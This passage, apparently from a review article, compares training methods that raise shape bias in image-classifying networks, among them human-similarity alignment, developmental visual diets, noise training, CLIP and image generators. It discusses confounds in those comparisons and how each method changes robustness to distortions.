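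These robustness figures compare each network with itself before retraining, and the retraining adds both human judgements and a large, capable teacher. Copying a strong network can improve a weaker one without any human data, so Muttenthaler and colleagues also made an unaligned control. Where the two versions gave different answers for a triplet, every participant in a further experiment sided more often with the version trained on human judgements, while the control's answers depended more on superficial features of style. This is good evidence that the human data changed the representation, but it does not establish how many of the 9.5 points come from that data.

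Making models more similar to people may also be the wrong aim for some uses. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that human judgements vary between individuals and cultures, contain contradictions, and depend on context, which their method ignores.

### Separating the goal from the rest

The methods differ in how much they change at once.

| Method | Training goal | What changes besides the goal |
|---|---|---|
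| Developmental visual diet | labels | only the quality and order of the images |
| ResNet-50 with diffusion noise | labels | noise in the images, longer training |
| Event-camera teacher | labels and a teacher's answers | the teacher's data |
| CLIP | matching pictures and captions | far more images, richer text |
| Image generators | producing pictures from text | data, network size, method of classifying |
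| Human similarity judgements | a teacher's similarity judgements | a large teacher, additional training |

The cleanest comparisons are between models trained with labels. The visual diet raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to as much as 90% with the same photographs, architecture and goal. ViT-22B, also a classifier, reached 87%, though with vastly more data and parameters. Label training alone therefore does not produce a preference for texture. It does so when combined with sharp, high-contrast photographs and, as Hermann and colleagues showed, small random crops.

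The effect of a new training goal is harder to isolate. The self-supervised networks of 2021 mostly behaved like label-trained ones when both used the same augmentation. The image-text and generative models did better, but no comparison here holds their data and size constant. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that their generators differ in training data, resolution and text encoder, so they can't attribute differences between the models to a single factor. A fair test would train a generator and a classifier of equal size on the same captioned images and score both with the same prompts.

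The methods that raise shape bias also differ in which image features they teach networks to use. Networks trained with noise or the visual diet rely on strong, mostly coarse structure and perform well on blurred images. Training on event data makes a network rely on sharp edges, and it is robust to heavy compression but fails when pixelation breaks up the edges. Networks trained on stylised photographs also depend on sharp contours and perform poorly on most kinds of blur. Two networks can have nearly the same shape bias but fail under different distortions, so the choice of method depends on which distortions the system will encounter.
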